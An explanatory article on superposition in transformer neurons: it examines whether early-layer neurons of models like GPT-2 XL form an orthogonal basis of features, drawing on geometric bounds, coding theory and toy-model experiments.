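# Do neurons in early transformer layers form an orthogonal basis of features? Superposition and the evidence

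## What it would mean for neurons to form an orthogonal basis

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers for each token, and passes those lists through a stack of layers that revise them to predict the next token. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron takes the current list of numbers for a token and returns one number, its activation, which is high for some tokens and low for others.

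Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute, would be much easier if every neuron stood for one recognisable property of the text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that listing the neurons of such a network would amount to listing its features. Researchers have long doubted this picture. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues were already discussing concepts spread across several units.

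People often ask whether the neurons in a transformer, at least those in the first few layers, form an orthogonal basis of features. This can mean at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Inside an MLP block

GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because several studies of early-layer neurons use it. According to Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) in *Neuropsychology of AI*, it has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each and represents each token with 1,600 numbers.

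Those 1,600 numbers make up the residual stream, a running vector that every part of the model reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions. Its MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) then works on each token separately, and this block holds the neurons. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the effect of the block on the residual stream $h$ as

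$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h) + b_{fc}\big) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

where $\gamma$ brings $h$ to a standard scale, the two $W$s are tables of learned weights, the two $b$s are learned offsets (biases), and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function.

Each neuron has a read vector, which is a row of $W_{fc}$ containing 1,600 weights, one for each number in the stream. The neuron multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds its bias. The resulting sum $z$ is large when the stream points in roughly the same direction as the read vector. GELU then turns $z$ into the activation by multiplying it by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A sum of 3 passes through almost unchanged, a sum of −3 becomes almost zero, and a sum of −1 becomes −0.16. (Many studies of small networks use ReLU instead, which keeps positive numbers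 and sets negative ones to exactly zero.) The neuron also has a write vector, which is a column of $W_{\text{proj}}$ and also 1,600 numbers long. The block scales the write vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream, so a neuron with activation zero adds nothing. All 6,400 neurons do this at once. Together, $W_{fc}$ and $W_{\text{proj}}$ hold about 20 million weights per layer, and across all 48 layers they make up roughly two thirds of the model.

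Some authors use "neuron" for any coordinate of any vector in the model. Gurnee and colleagues use it only for the values that come straight out of the nonlinearity, which prevents confusion because the block involves two spaces. Activation space has 6,400 dimensions, one per neuron, while the residual stream has 1,600. Before GELU is applied, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the same 1,600 numbers, so the neurons cannot vary independently even though each has its own coordinate.

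### The vocabulary

Two vectors are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, which makes their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) zero. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal vectors, and −1 for opposite ones. A basis is a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to build every vector in the space in exactly one way. In an orthogonal basis, all pairs meet at right angles, so one can calculate how much of each basis vector a given vector contains without considering the others.

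"Feature" is harder to define, but it roughly means a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token is a French noun". Gurnee and colleagues require that most humans would recognise the property. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, prefer to count any units the network cannot break down further, whether or not people can name them. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions without settling on any. Most of the literature assumes that features are linear, meaning that each has its own direction and the vector for a token is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

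A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Because "feature" is loosely defined, a neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons could be counted as having three features or one. Gurnee and colleagues call such a neuron faceted and reserve "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to things as unrelated as dice and poetry, but they concede that nobody has a formal test for shared meaning.

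Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be orthogonal, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, an error called interference. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate this when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because sparse features rarely occur together and so rarely interfere.

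Researchers also look for directions other than the neuron axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and it never returns more directions than the space has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. That set may contain many times more directions than the space has dimensions, and they don't have to be orthogonal.

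### Four claims in one sentence

The weakest reading, the coordinate claim, is that the axes of activation space are orthogonal. The axis of neuron 17 is the vector with a 1 in place 17 and a 0 everywhere else, and the dot product of any two such vectors is zero. This is as true of an untrained copy of GPT-2 XL with random weights as it is of the trained model, so it carries no information about what any neuron responds to. Even if two neurons fired on exactly the same tokens, their axes would still be orthogonal.

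People usually want to know whether interpretable features lie along those axes, one feature to an axis. Only evidence about what makes neurons fire, and what their firing does, can settle this alignment claim. The claim specifies one feature to an axis because several features can share an axis. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer of 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Since a text is hardly ever both, later layers can use the context to distinguish the two. All 200 features lie exactly along neuron axes, yet every neuron is polysemantic and the layer is in superposition. Elhage and colleagues treat alignment as the strictest of four properties a representation might have, after being decomposable into features, being linear, and being free of superposition. They expect the first two to be widespread and the others to hold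 only sometimes.

The weight claim is that the read vectors of a layer's neurons, or their write vectors, are mutually orthogonal in the residual stream. This cannot be literally true of GPT-2 XL, because a 1,600-dimensional space can hold at most 1,600 mutually orthogonal vectors and each layer has 6,400 of each kind. We could measure whether most pairs are nearly orthogonal, but that would reveal little about meaning. Gurnee and colleagues describe how a neuron can detect the phrase "social security" just by combining a signal that the previous token was "social" with a signal that the current one is "security". A neuron for "social media" would read the same "social" signal, so the two read vectors would overlap even if each neuron responded only to its own phrase.

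The component claim concerns whether the things a single neuron combines are orthogonal to one another. It comes from *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* by Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), who describe a neuron as a "categorical vector space" whose basis consists of sub-dimensions drawn from neurons in the previous layer. They conclude that this basis is not orthogonal because the sub-dimensions partly converge in meaning. The paper builds on their earlier work on layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL, the model's first two layers. For these layers, a sub-dimension is a group of tokens that strongly activate both a layer-1 neuron and one particular layer-0 neuron with a strong connection to it. They offer their account as an alternative to superposition that does not contradict it. The account bears on the alignment claim only indirectly, because whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on whether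 its components are unrelated features or facets of one thing, not on the angle between them.

### Why features might follow the neuron axes

A space of 6,400 dimensions has infinitely many orthogonal bases. The nonlinearity is the reason to expect features to follow the neuron axes rather than another basis, as the contrast with the residual stream shows.

Suppose we apply the same arbitrary rotation to every vector in the residual stream and adjust all the weights that read from it to match. Every dot product between the stream and a read vector stays the same, so the model computes the same thing, even though all 1,600 coordinates now mean something else. (The normalisation step's separate scale factor for each coordinate must first be moved into the read weights.) Elhage and colleagues make the same argument about word embeddings. Applying any invertible transformation to the embeddings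 and undoing it in the next weights leaves the model identical. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect features to lie along the stream's coordinates, though Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that quirks of the optimiser might favour some axes.

Neurons cannot be rotated in the same way, because the result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after the activation function. For example, two neurons might have sums of 1 and −1 and, for simplicity, use ReLU. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Changing the write vectors therefore cannot compensate for rotating the neurons. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) makes the same point with a 90-degree rotation and adds that reordering the coordinates does no harm. *Interfaces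 and Modules* (2026) lists the changes that are still allowed. Any function that acts on each coordinate separately allows reordering. ReLU also allows the weights into a neuron to be multiplied by a positive factor if the weights out of it are divided by the same factor. GELU does not allow this, so of these changes GPT-2 XL allows only reordering, which leaves the set of axes unchanged.

Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. Gurnee and colleagues give a reason why features might align with these axes. Each neuron has its own GELU, so a feature with its own neuron can vary freely, whereas features that share a neuron may interfere badly. Training may still not produce this alignment, either because it fails to reach it or because the neurons are more useful for something else. Elhage and colleagues state explicitly that a privileged basis does not guarantee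 alignment. Without one, though, there would be little point in asking whether a single neuron is interpretable.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons don't necessarily indicate superposition, although researchers often treat them as direct evidence of it. A layer with two neurons is enough to show the difference.

Suppose the layer represents two features, one along the direction (1, 1) with strength A and the other along (1, −1) with strength B. The first neuron's activation is A + B and the second's is A − B, so both neurons respond to both features. If the features were unrelated, someone looking at the texts that excite the first neuron would call it polysemantic. But the two feature directions are orthogonal, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and both strengths can be recovered exactly. Half the sum of the activations is A, and half the difference is B. For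 example, if A is 3 and B is 1, the activations are 4 and 2, from which we recover 3 and 1. The neurons respond to both features only because the feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes.

If the stream is two-dimensional with one feature on each axis, and the read vectors are also (1, 1) and (1, −1), then the weight claim holds perfectly in this layer, but the alignment claim fails for both neurons.

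If we add a third feature along (1, 0), three features share two dimensions, which is superposition. When only the third is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the readouts for A and B each return one half, although neither feature is present. Someone looking at the first neuron alone would hardly notice the difference, because it was already polysemantic and now responds to one more feature. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the feature directions rather than by the neurons. Under this definition, the directions must overlap, and a single decoder of some stated kind must still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

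The reverse implication does hold, because if a layer has more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) spells out this pigeonhole argument. Gurnee and colleagues point out that one neuron is enough to demonstrate polysemanticity, but conclusively demonstrating superposition requires identifying more features than there are neurons. For GPT-2 XL, that means more than 6,400 features in an MLP layer, or more than 1,600 in the residual stream. An MLP layer with one feature on each of its 6,400 neurons would fully satisfy the alignment claim, but if it wrote each feature separately into the residual stream, the stream would be in superposition.

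The rotated layer is a clean counterexample, but as drawn it has no nonlinearity, and adding one makes it an awkward way to store features. When B alone is present at strength 1, the second neuron needs an activation of −1. GELU turns a sum of −1 into −0.16 and the first neuron's sum of 1 into 0.84, so the readout gives 0.34 for A, which is absent, and only half the correct value for B. Large positive biases would fix this by keeping both neurons in the range where GELU is nearly linear, and Elhage and colleagues observed the same solution in small ReLU networks. But the neurons then do nothing that a linear map could not do. Rotated features are therefore possible in a real MLP layer, but they are somewhat surprising and need an explanation.

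*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives several reasons why a network might mix features in one neuron even when it could keep them separate. One is that training stops short of the best solution. The post reports experiments with small networks that had to compute absolute values of sparse inputs, or the logical AND of pairs of inputs, tasks that a network with one feature per neuron can solve perfectly. Under many settings, training got stuck at a small error. Wider networks reached zero error, but most of their solutions were still polysemantic. Sparsity makes the problem worse, because if two features almost never occur together, a neuron that mixes them almost never causes a mistake, and the pressure to separate them may be too weak to overcome regularisation or the noise of training. Random starting weights can also assign two features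 to one neuron, and training can then reinforce the overlap.

When two properties nearly always occur together in the data, a network may also represent their weighted combination with one neuron instead of using two. People can easily miss these correlations, for example those that cameras and image processing introduce into photographs.

Or the computation may need the mixture. To multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$, a network can use the identity

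$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big]$$

and let its neurons approximate the two squares piece by piece. Each neuron then reads either $x+y$ or $x-y$, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) once more. A four-neuron network that learned multiplication from examples arrived at roughly this solution. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic. One could equally say that $x+y$ and $x-y$ are the features the network uses, in which case the neurons are monosemantic and the researcher began with the wrong list. The post grants that this is partly a matter of perspective, and the same reply is available against many reports of polysemantic neurons, though it gets less convincing the stranger the mixture.

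In the remaining routes, features are not directions. In one vision network, researchers at the company Conjecture found that multiplying a layer's activations by a constant could change the label from cougar to fire screen, which should not happen if direction alone carried the meaning. They still expect linear features to account for the vast majority of what networks do, because linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) and steering (adding a direction to change behaviour) work well in practice. A network could also memorise its data in a dense binary code, where each unit carries one bit of an arbitrary label and no unit or direction has a meaning of its own. Theorists have built such networks by hand, but these often need weights too extreme for ordinary training to find.

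The post acknowledges that it demonstrates none of this in a real language model, and it estimates that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers observe. It also acknowledges that neither correlation nor mixed computation can explain why some neurons in language models fire strongly on things with no plausible connection. That leaves imperfect training as the most serious rival to superposition.

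## What geometry and coding theory allow

The weight claim cannot hold exactly in GPT-2 XL, because each layer has more read and write vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. The model's 50,257 token embeddings, which it looks up before layer 0, cannot all be mutually orthogonal either. However, these sets need to deviate only slightly from orthogonality.

### How nearly orthogonal many vectors can be

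The Welch bound puts a floor under the overlap. For $N$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $N$ greater than $d$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different vectors satisfies

$$\max_{i \neq j} |\cos\theta_{ij}| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}}$$

Shi and colleagues outline the proof. Suppose every vector is scaled to length 1 and all the dot products are put in an $N \times N$ table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to $N$. Because the vectors have $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ eigenvalues are nonzero. The squares of the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and that total is at least $N^2/d$, with equality when the $d$ eigenvalues are equal. The diagonal contributes $N$, so the $N(N-1)$ entries off the diagonal contribute at least $N(N-d)/d$. Their average square is therefore at least $(N-d)/(d(N-1))$, and the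 largest square is at least the average.

The floor is about 0.022 (88.8 degrees) for the 6,400 read vectors and about 0.025 (88.6 degrees) for the token embeddings.

Random vectors come close to this. Suppose we set each of a vector's 1,600 entries to $+1/\sqrt{1600}$ or $-1/\sqrt{1600}$ by tossing a coin. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of 1,600 values of +1 or −1, and its typical (root-mean-square) size is $1/\sqrt{1600} = 0.025$. The Welch floor also applies to this typical size, because its proof bounds the average squared dot product. Random vectors are therefore only about 15% worse than the best possible arrangement when there are 6,400 of them, and within 2% of it when there are 50,257.

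Among 20 million pairs, a few will overlap much more than is typical. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) also bounds the largest overlap, and its formula gives the last column below.

| Vectors in 1,600 dimensions | Lowest possible maximum cosine | Typical cosine if random | With 99% probability, no random pair exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 (read vectors) | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.17 |
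| 50,257 (token embeddings) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.18 |
| 1 billion | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.24 |

The last row shows how easy near-orthogonality is to achieve. The same reasoning underlies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result on mapping points into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. A random projection of $N$ orthogonal axes into $d$ dimensions roughly preserves the angles between them. For any one pair, the chance that the cosine exceeds $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$, which shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of $N$. A width $d$ of order $\log N/\mu^2$ is therefore enough to keep the cosine of every pair below $\mu$, so for a fixed $\mu$ the number of vectors can grow exponentially with the width.

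An untrained model with random weights would therefore have near-orthogonal read vectors anyway, so finding them in a trained model would not be evidence that training had separated anything. A low average squared cosine can also mislead, because it doesn't rule out duplicates. If the 6,400 read vectors were four copies of one set of 1,600 orthogonal vectors, 99.95% of the pairs would be exactly orthogonal and the average squared cosine would equal its theoretical minimum, yet each neuron would share its read vector with three others.

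### What it costs to read features back

Directions that overlap slightly are harmless only if the layer can still recover the features stored along them. Suppose there are $N$ features with unit-length directions $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and $k$ of them are active on some input, with strengths $z_j$ between −1 and 1. The layer holds the vector $h = \sum_j z_j a_j$. Taking the dot product with the direction of feature $i$ gives

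$$\langle a_i, h\rangle = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \langle a_i, a_j\rangle$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Terms of opposite sign partly cancel, and for random directions in 1,600 dimensions the total is typically no more than about $0.025\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.11 with 20 active features and 0.25 with 100. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and the total approaches $k\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest cosine.

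To keep the worst-case error below $\varepsilon$, $\mu$ must stay below $\varepsilon/k$. By the formula above, random directions satisfy this at a width of order $k^2 \log N$. Garg and colleagues prove that no linear decoder (one fixed set of readout vectors) can work with a much smaller width. Even if the readout vectors can differ from the feature directions, the width must be at least of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{N}{k}$.

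Their proof tabulates each readout's response to each feature. The table has rank at most $d$ and a diagonal close to 1, so a theorem by Noga Alon implies that some off-diagonal entry must be large if $d$ is too small. The same is true of every sufficiently large subset of the features, so each such subset contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of links in a graph where every large group of points contains a link. If features are the points and interfering pairs are the links, the theorem implies that some readout picks up more than $\varepsilon/k$ from each of at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these disturbances have the same sign, so the readout's error exceeds $\varepsilon$ when those $k$ features are active together.

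A nonlinear decoder can work with a width of order $k \log(N/k)$. The standard method, basis pursuit, finds the combination of feature strengths that produces the observed vector with the smallest sum of absolute values. It solves a new optimisation problem for each input, so it can exploit the small number of active features. It also needs well-behaved directions, which random ones are with high probability. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width this method requires, while it roughly quadruples the width a linear decoder requires.

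Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, attributes the square to the requirement that one decoder work for every combination of active features. If we fix one set of $k$ active features and draw the directions at random, a linear decoder needs only order $k \log N$ dimensions to succeed with high probability. In 1,600 dimensions with 50,257 features, Vompa's formula covers 12 active features, each recovered to within one half, with 99% probability. At the same tolerance and probability, the construction by Garg and colleagues covers only 2, but it holds for every possible pair. Vompa's probability is partly over the random draw of directions, whereas a trained model has one fixed set, and the features active in real text are not independent of what the model learned. Vompa's bound therefore applies only to the extent that the model's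 directions behave like random ones.

The nonlinearity also reduces average error. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. ReLU$(h)$ and ReLU$(-h)$ recover both features unless both are active, and at $p = 0.01$ this explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are. With 6,400 uncorrelated features of equal variance in 1,600 dimensions, every linear readout misses at least three quarters of the total variance. Rare features have little variance, so small false readings on absent features add up to a large relative error. A nonlinearity can remove these readings. A linear probe's poor score on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is missing.

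A simple nonlinearity does not help with the harder task of succeeding on every combination. Garg and colleagues show that the near-quadratic requirement remains after adding a bias and an increasing activation function, because whenever the output separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the linear sum would separate them too. A neuron is such a readout. GELU is not strictly increasing, but its output is positive exactly when its input is, so the argument holds for a GPT-2 XL neuron that signals a feature by a positive activation. It also applies to the encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and Vompa infers that language models could pack features more densely than such autoencoders can recover. The size of the next layer is another limit, which Garg and colleagues mention in closing. A layer may hold exponentially many readable features, but a next layer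 with 6,400 neurons can compute only 6,400 readouts.

### Which vectors need to be orthogonal

Garg and colleagues show that features can be separately readable even when their directions are far from orthogonal. Let "cat" have the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Reading "cat" with (1, −1) and "happy" with (0, 1) recovers both strengths exactly, since each readout vector is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. They extend this to large sets of features by adding one large vector to all the feature directions and a different one to all the readouts. Every pair of feature directions can then have a cosine close to 1, and so can every pair of readouts, while the features remain readable. Different features are guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal only if all the feature and readout vectors have lengths close to 1, in which case each readout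 also points along its own feature's direction.

The weight claim is therefore a poor guide to interference, which depends on the overlap between one neuron's write vector and a later neuron's read vector. Orthogonality among the read vectors, or among the write vectors, is neither necessary nor sufficient for neurons to communicate without interference. Likewise, high cosine similarities among a model's token embeddings would not by themselves show that the model confuses the tokens.

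Well-spread directions can also fail. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which is the widest spacing possible for three. If all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, the same result as when no feature is active. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart, so the guarantee has to exclude one of them.

### How many features can be active at once

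*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* considers an easier goal, recovering which features are active but not how strongly. Each feature in the vector $x$ is either 0 or 1, the columns of a matrix $W$ are the feature directions, and the decoder is $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. The decoder succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features. Elhage and colleagues used the same decoder in their trained toy models, but the theorems here are about matrices that are specified rather than learned.

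If each feature is active independently with the same small probability, and the directions are evenly spread with low overlap, the decoder succeeds with high probability as long as the expected number of active features stays well below $d/\log N$. If it must succeed on every combination, the limit falls to about $\sqrt{d}$. For random Gaussian directions the guarantee is of order $\sqrt{d/\log N}$. For equiangular tight frames, the arrangements that meet the Welch bound exactly, the paper gives the precise limit when $N > d + 1$:

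$$k = \left\lfloor \tfrac{1}{2} \left\lceil \sqrt{\tfrac{d(N-1)}{N-d}} \,\right\rceil \right\rfloor$$

The square root is one divided by the Welch floor. In 1,600 dimensions, the formula gives 23 active features out of 6,400, or 20 out of 50,257, if frames of those sizes exist. Such frames exist only for some combinations of $N$ and $d$.

The average-case guarantee grows faster with width, but its constants make it weaker than the worst-case theorem at this scale. For the same hypothetical frame of 6,400 directions, it guarantees 99% success only up to about 8 active features on average, while the worst-case theorem covers 23. The average-case guarantee becomes the stronger one only in considerably wider layers. A layer can store exponentially many features, but for a model of GPT-2 XL's size the tighter constraint is the number active at once, which is unknown.

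### Storing features and computing with them

A network must also combine the features it stores, as in the "social security" example, and coding theory has separate results for this kind of computation.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that must output the logical AND of $M$ chosen pairs of input features. Storing the $M$ answers takes only about $\log M$ dimensions if few are active at once, but another counting argument shows that computing them takes at least order $\sqrt{M \log M}$ neurons. The same architecture must be able to compute any list of $M$ pairs, in any order, by changing only its parameters. There are at least $M!$ such lists, and each needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must carry at least $\log_2 (M!)$ bits, roughly $M \log_2 M$. If the network has a fixed number of $n \times n$ weight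 matrices and each weight carries a fixed number of bits, then $n^2$ must be at least of order $M \log M$. Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most order $n^2/\log n$ features.

The bound holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, less than half, of the test inputs, each of which activates the two members of one listed pair. But it assumes fixed depth and precision and a fixed order of outputs (without a fixed order, Adler and Shavit can prove only a weaker version). Most importantly, it applies to an architecture that must handle every list. A network that computes only one particular function can be much smaller. Shi and colleagues cite a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that computes every pairwise AND of its inputs with a width of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. This is below Adler and Shavit's bound but doesn't contradict it, because the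 construction's list of outputs never changes.

Even so, the upper limit is far above one feature per neuron. A GPT-2 XL MLP block has 6,400 neurons and roughly 20 million weights. If each weight stores one useful bit, the block can compute at most about a million such ANDs. With 16 bits per weight, the limit rises to about 15 million.

Adler and Shavit also show how to get near the bound, with a network of order $\sqrt{M}\log M$ neurons that is always correct when at most two inputs are active. In the simplest case, where each input belongs to only one pair, the network assigns every AND its own random group of neurons and sends both of its inputs to all of them. A bias of −1 leaves each neuron in the group at 1 if both inputs are active and at 0 if only one is. Because the groups overlap, there are stray activations, so the next step averages over each group, re-encodes the answers and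 removes the remaining noise with a threshold. Each neuron belongs to a great many groups, so someone inspecting it alone would find that it responds to many unrelated pairs.

Gradient descent may not find such a network, even though one exists. Finding the network's outputs in a trained model would not show that training had produced it, because Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random one-layer networks already make all pairwise ANDs linearly readable. A probe for an AND can therefore succeed even if training did not create that feature and no later layer uses it.

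### From possible arrangements to trained networks

In all of these results, the directions are designed or drawn at random. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) try to connect the guarantees to networks that have learned from data in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. First, identifiability theory, which asks when data determine the hidden causes behind them, is supposed to show that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features up to linear mixing. Compressed sensing then gives conditions under which sparse coding can undo the mixing. The last step measures how interpretable people find the results, because nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

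Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, set out the model behind the first step. Sparse hidden variables generate the data through an unknown nonlinear function, and the network maps the data to activations through a second nonlinear function. The combined map from variables to activations must be linear if it is invertible, every variable matters for the task, and training reaches the global optimum. As an illustration, they added a vision network's activations for an image of an elephant to those for an image of a pink ball, and the sum resembled its activations for an image of both. Ten further examples gave the same result relative to a baseline, but adding the raw pixels did not work.

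This is evidence for linear features, but not for or against superposition. Klindt and colleagues use "superposition" to mean additivity, and a network with one feature per neuron is also additive. The assumption of a global optimum is also strong, given how often training got stuck in the LessWrong experiments.

The qualification "up to linear mixing" is important for the alignment claim. A layer with its features on the neuron axes satisfies the theorem, and so does the same layer with its features rotated 45 degrees away from them. Even where all the assumptions hold, the theory does not determine how the features are oriented relative to the neurons, which can only be found by examining trained networks.

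## Small models that store features in too few dimensions

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, so they can't compare the number of features with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore generated artificial data with features they had chosen, and trained networks on it that were small enough to inspect completely.

### The storage model

Each input is a list $x$ of $N$ numbers, and each number is the strength of one feature. It is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. In the basic experiments all features have the same sparsity and occur independently. The calculations below use $p = 1 - S$, the probability that a feature is present. The network squeezes the $N$ numbers into $d$ hidden numbers, where $d$ is smaller than $N$, and then tries to reproduce the input:

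$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction of feature $i$. The same weights do the decoding, so the network reads each feature along that feature's own direction. The bias $b$ lets the network output a typical value for a feature it doesn't store, and a negative bias can remove small false readings. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

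where the importance $I_i$ sets how heavily errors on feature $i$ count. To vary sparsity, Elhage and colleagues train separate networks on data with different values of $S$. They also train a version without the ReLU for comparison.

In a trained network, the diagonal entries of the matrix $W^\top W$ are the squared lengths of the feature directions, which are about 1 for a stored feature and 0 for an ignored one. The other entries are the overlaps between features.

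### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest interesting case, two equally important features must share one hidden number. The network could dedicate the dimension to one feature, with $W = (1, 0)$, and always guess the mean of the other. The stored feature then comes back exactly. The other has mean $p/2$ and mean square $p/3$, because the square of a uniform number between 0 and 1 averages one third. Guessing the mean costs the variance, which is

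$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

The network could also store the features as an opposite pair, with $W = (1, -1)$. The hidden number is then $x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. When only one feature is present, both outputs are exact, because the ReLU sets the absent feature's negative value to zero. When both are present, say with strengths 0.7 and 0.2, the hidden number is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each output is too low by 0.2, the smaller of the two strengths.

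The total squared error is therefore twice the square of the smaller strength. The smaller of two independent uniform numbers exceeds $m$ with probability $(1-m)^2$, so its density is $2(1-m)$ and its mean square is

$$\int_0^1 2m^2(1-m)\,dm = \frac{1}{6}$$

Both features are present with probability $p^2$, so the pair's expected loss is $p^2 \times 2 \times \frac{1}{6} = p^2/3$. This is lower than the dedicated solution's loss when $p$ is below 4/7. The pair's loss is about a ninth of the dedicated solution's at $p = 0.1$ and about a hundredth at $p = 0.01$.

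The pair works only because of the ReLU. In a linear network, each feature produces a negative value for the other even when it occurs alone and the other should be zero. With the best possible bias, the pair's loss is then exactly twice that of the dedicated solution, however rare the features are.

When the second feature is less important than the first, the pair is better only at lower $p$. If the first has importance 1 and the second has importance $I < 1$, the same calculation gives a crossing point of $p = 4I/(2+5I)$, or 0.16 for a feature one tenth as important. The crossing point also depends on the distribution of feature strengths. Shi and colleagues compare the two solutions for features that are always 0 or 1 and find that the pair is better below $p = 1/2$. They assume that the network outputs 0 for the feature it drops. If it outputs the mean instead, the crossing point falls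 to 1/3.

These crossing points compare just two simple solutions, but training can produce others. For example, adding a small positive bias always improves the opposite pair, because it partly corrects outputs that are too low when both features are present. The best opposite pair therefore still beats the dedicated solution slightly beyond 4/7. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reports another solution for common features that are both important. The network gives both features the same direction, with weights of about 0.71, so each output is roughly the average of the two strengths. McGrath's calculation leaves out the biases. If the dedicated solution can use a bias to output the mean of the feature it drops, the two solutions have exactly the same loss for equally important features.

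### An abrupt change as features become rarer

Larger networks behave similarly. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important at right angles to one another and output the average value of each of the other 15. This solution resembles PCA, and the linear network found it at every sparsity.

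With the ReLU, as the features became rarer, the network began to store some of the less important ones in opposite pairs, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature overlapped with others. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern. With five features in a plane, the network stored only two features, in orthogonal directions, when the data were dense. It stored four as two opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90%.

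To isolate the transition, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension and varied $p$ and the relative importance of the second feature. They trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the one with the highest loss. The network either ignored the second feature, dedicated the dimension to it, or stored both features in the dimension with opposite signs. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp, and they call this a phase change. The calculation above shows how it can happen, since the better $W$ jumps from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$ where two loss curves cross.

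The change isn't equally sharp everywhere, as McGrath found that the best weights move smoothly between some of the regions. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who also replicated the experiments, reported that the diagram looks quite different with other activation functions. GPT-2 XL uses GELU, so the thresholds from these networks don't carry over to it.

The loss also shows why overlaps are so often negative. When features are very rare, nearly every input contains at most one. For a single active feature of strength 1, summing over which feature it is, the loss is

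$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2$$

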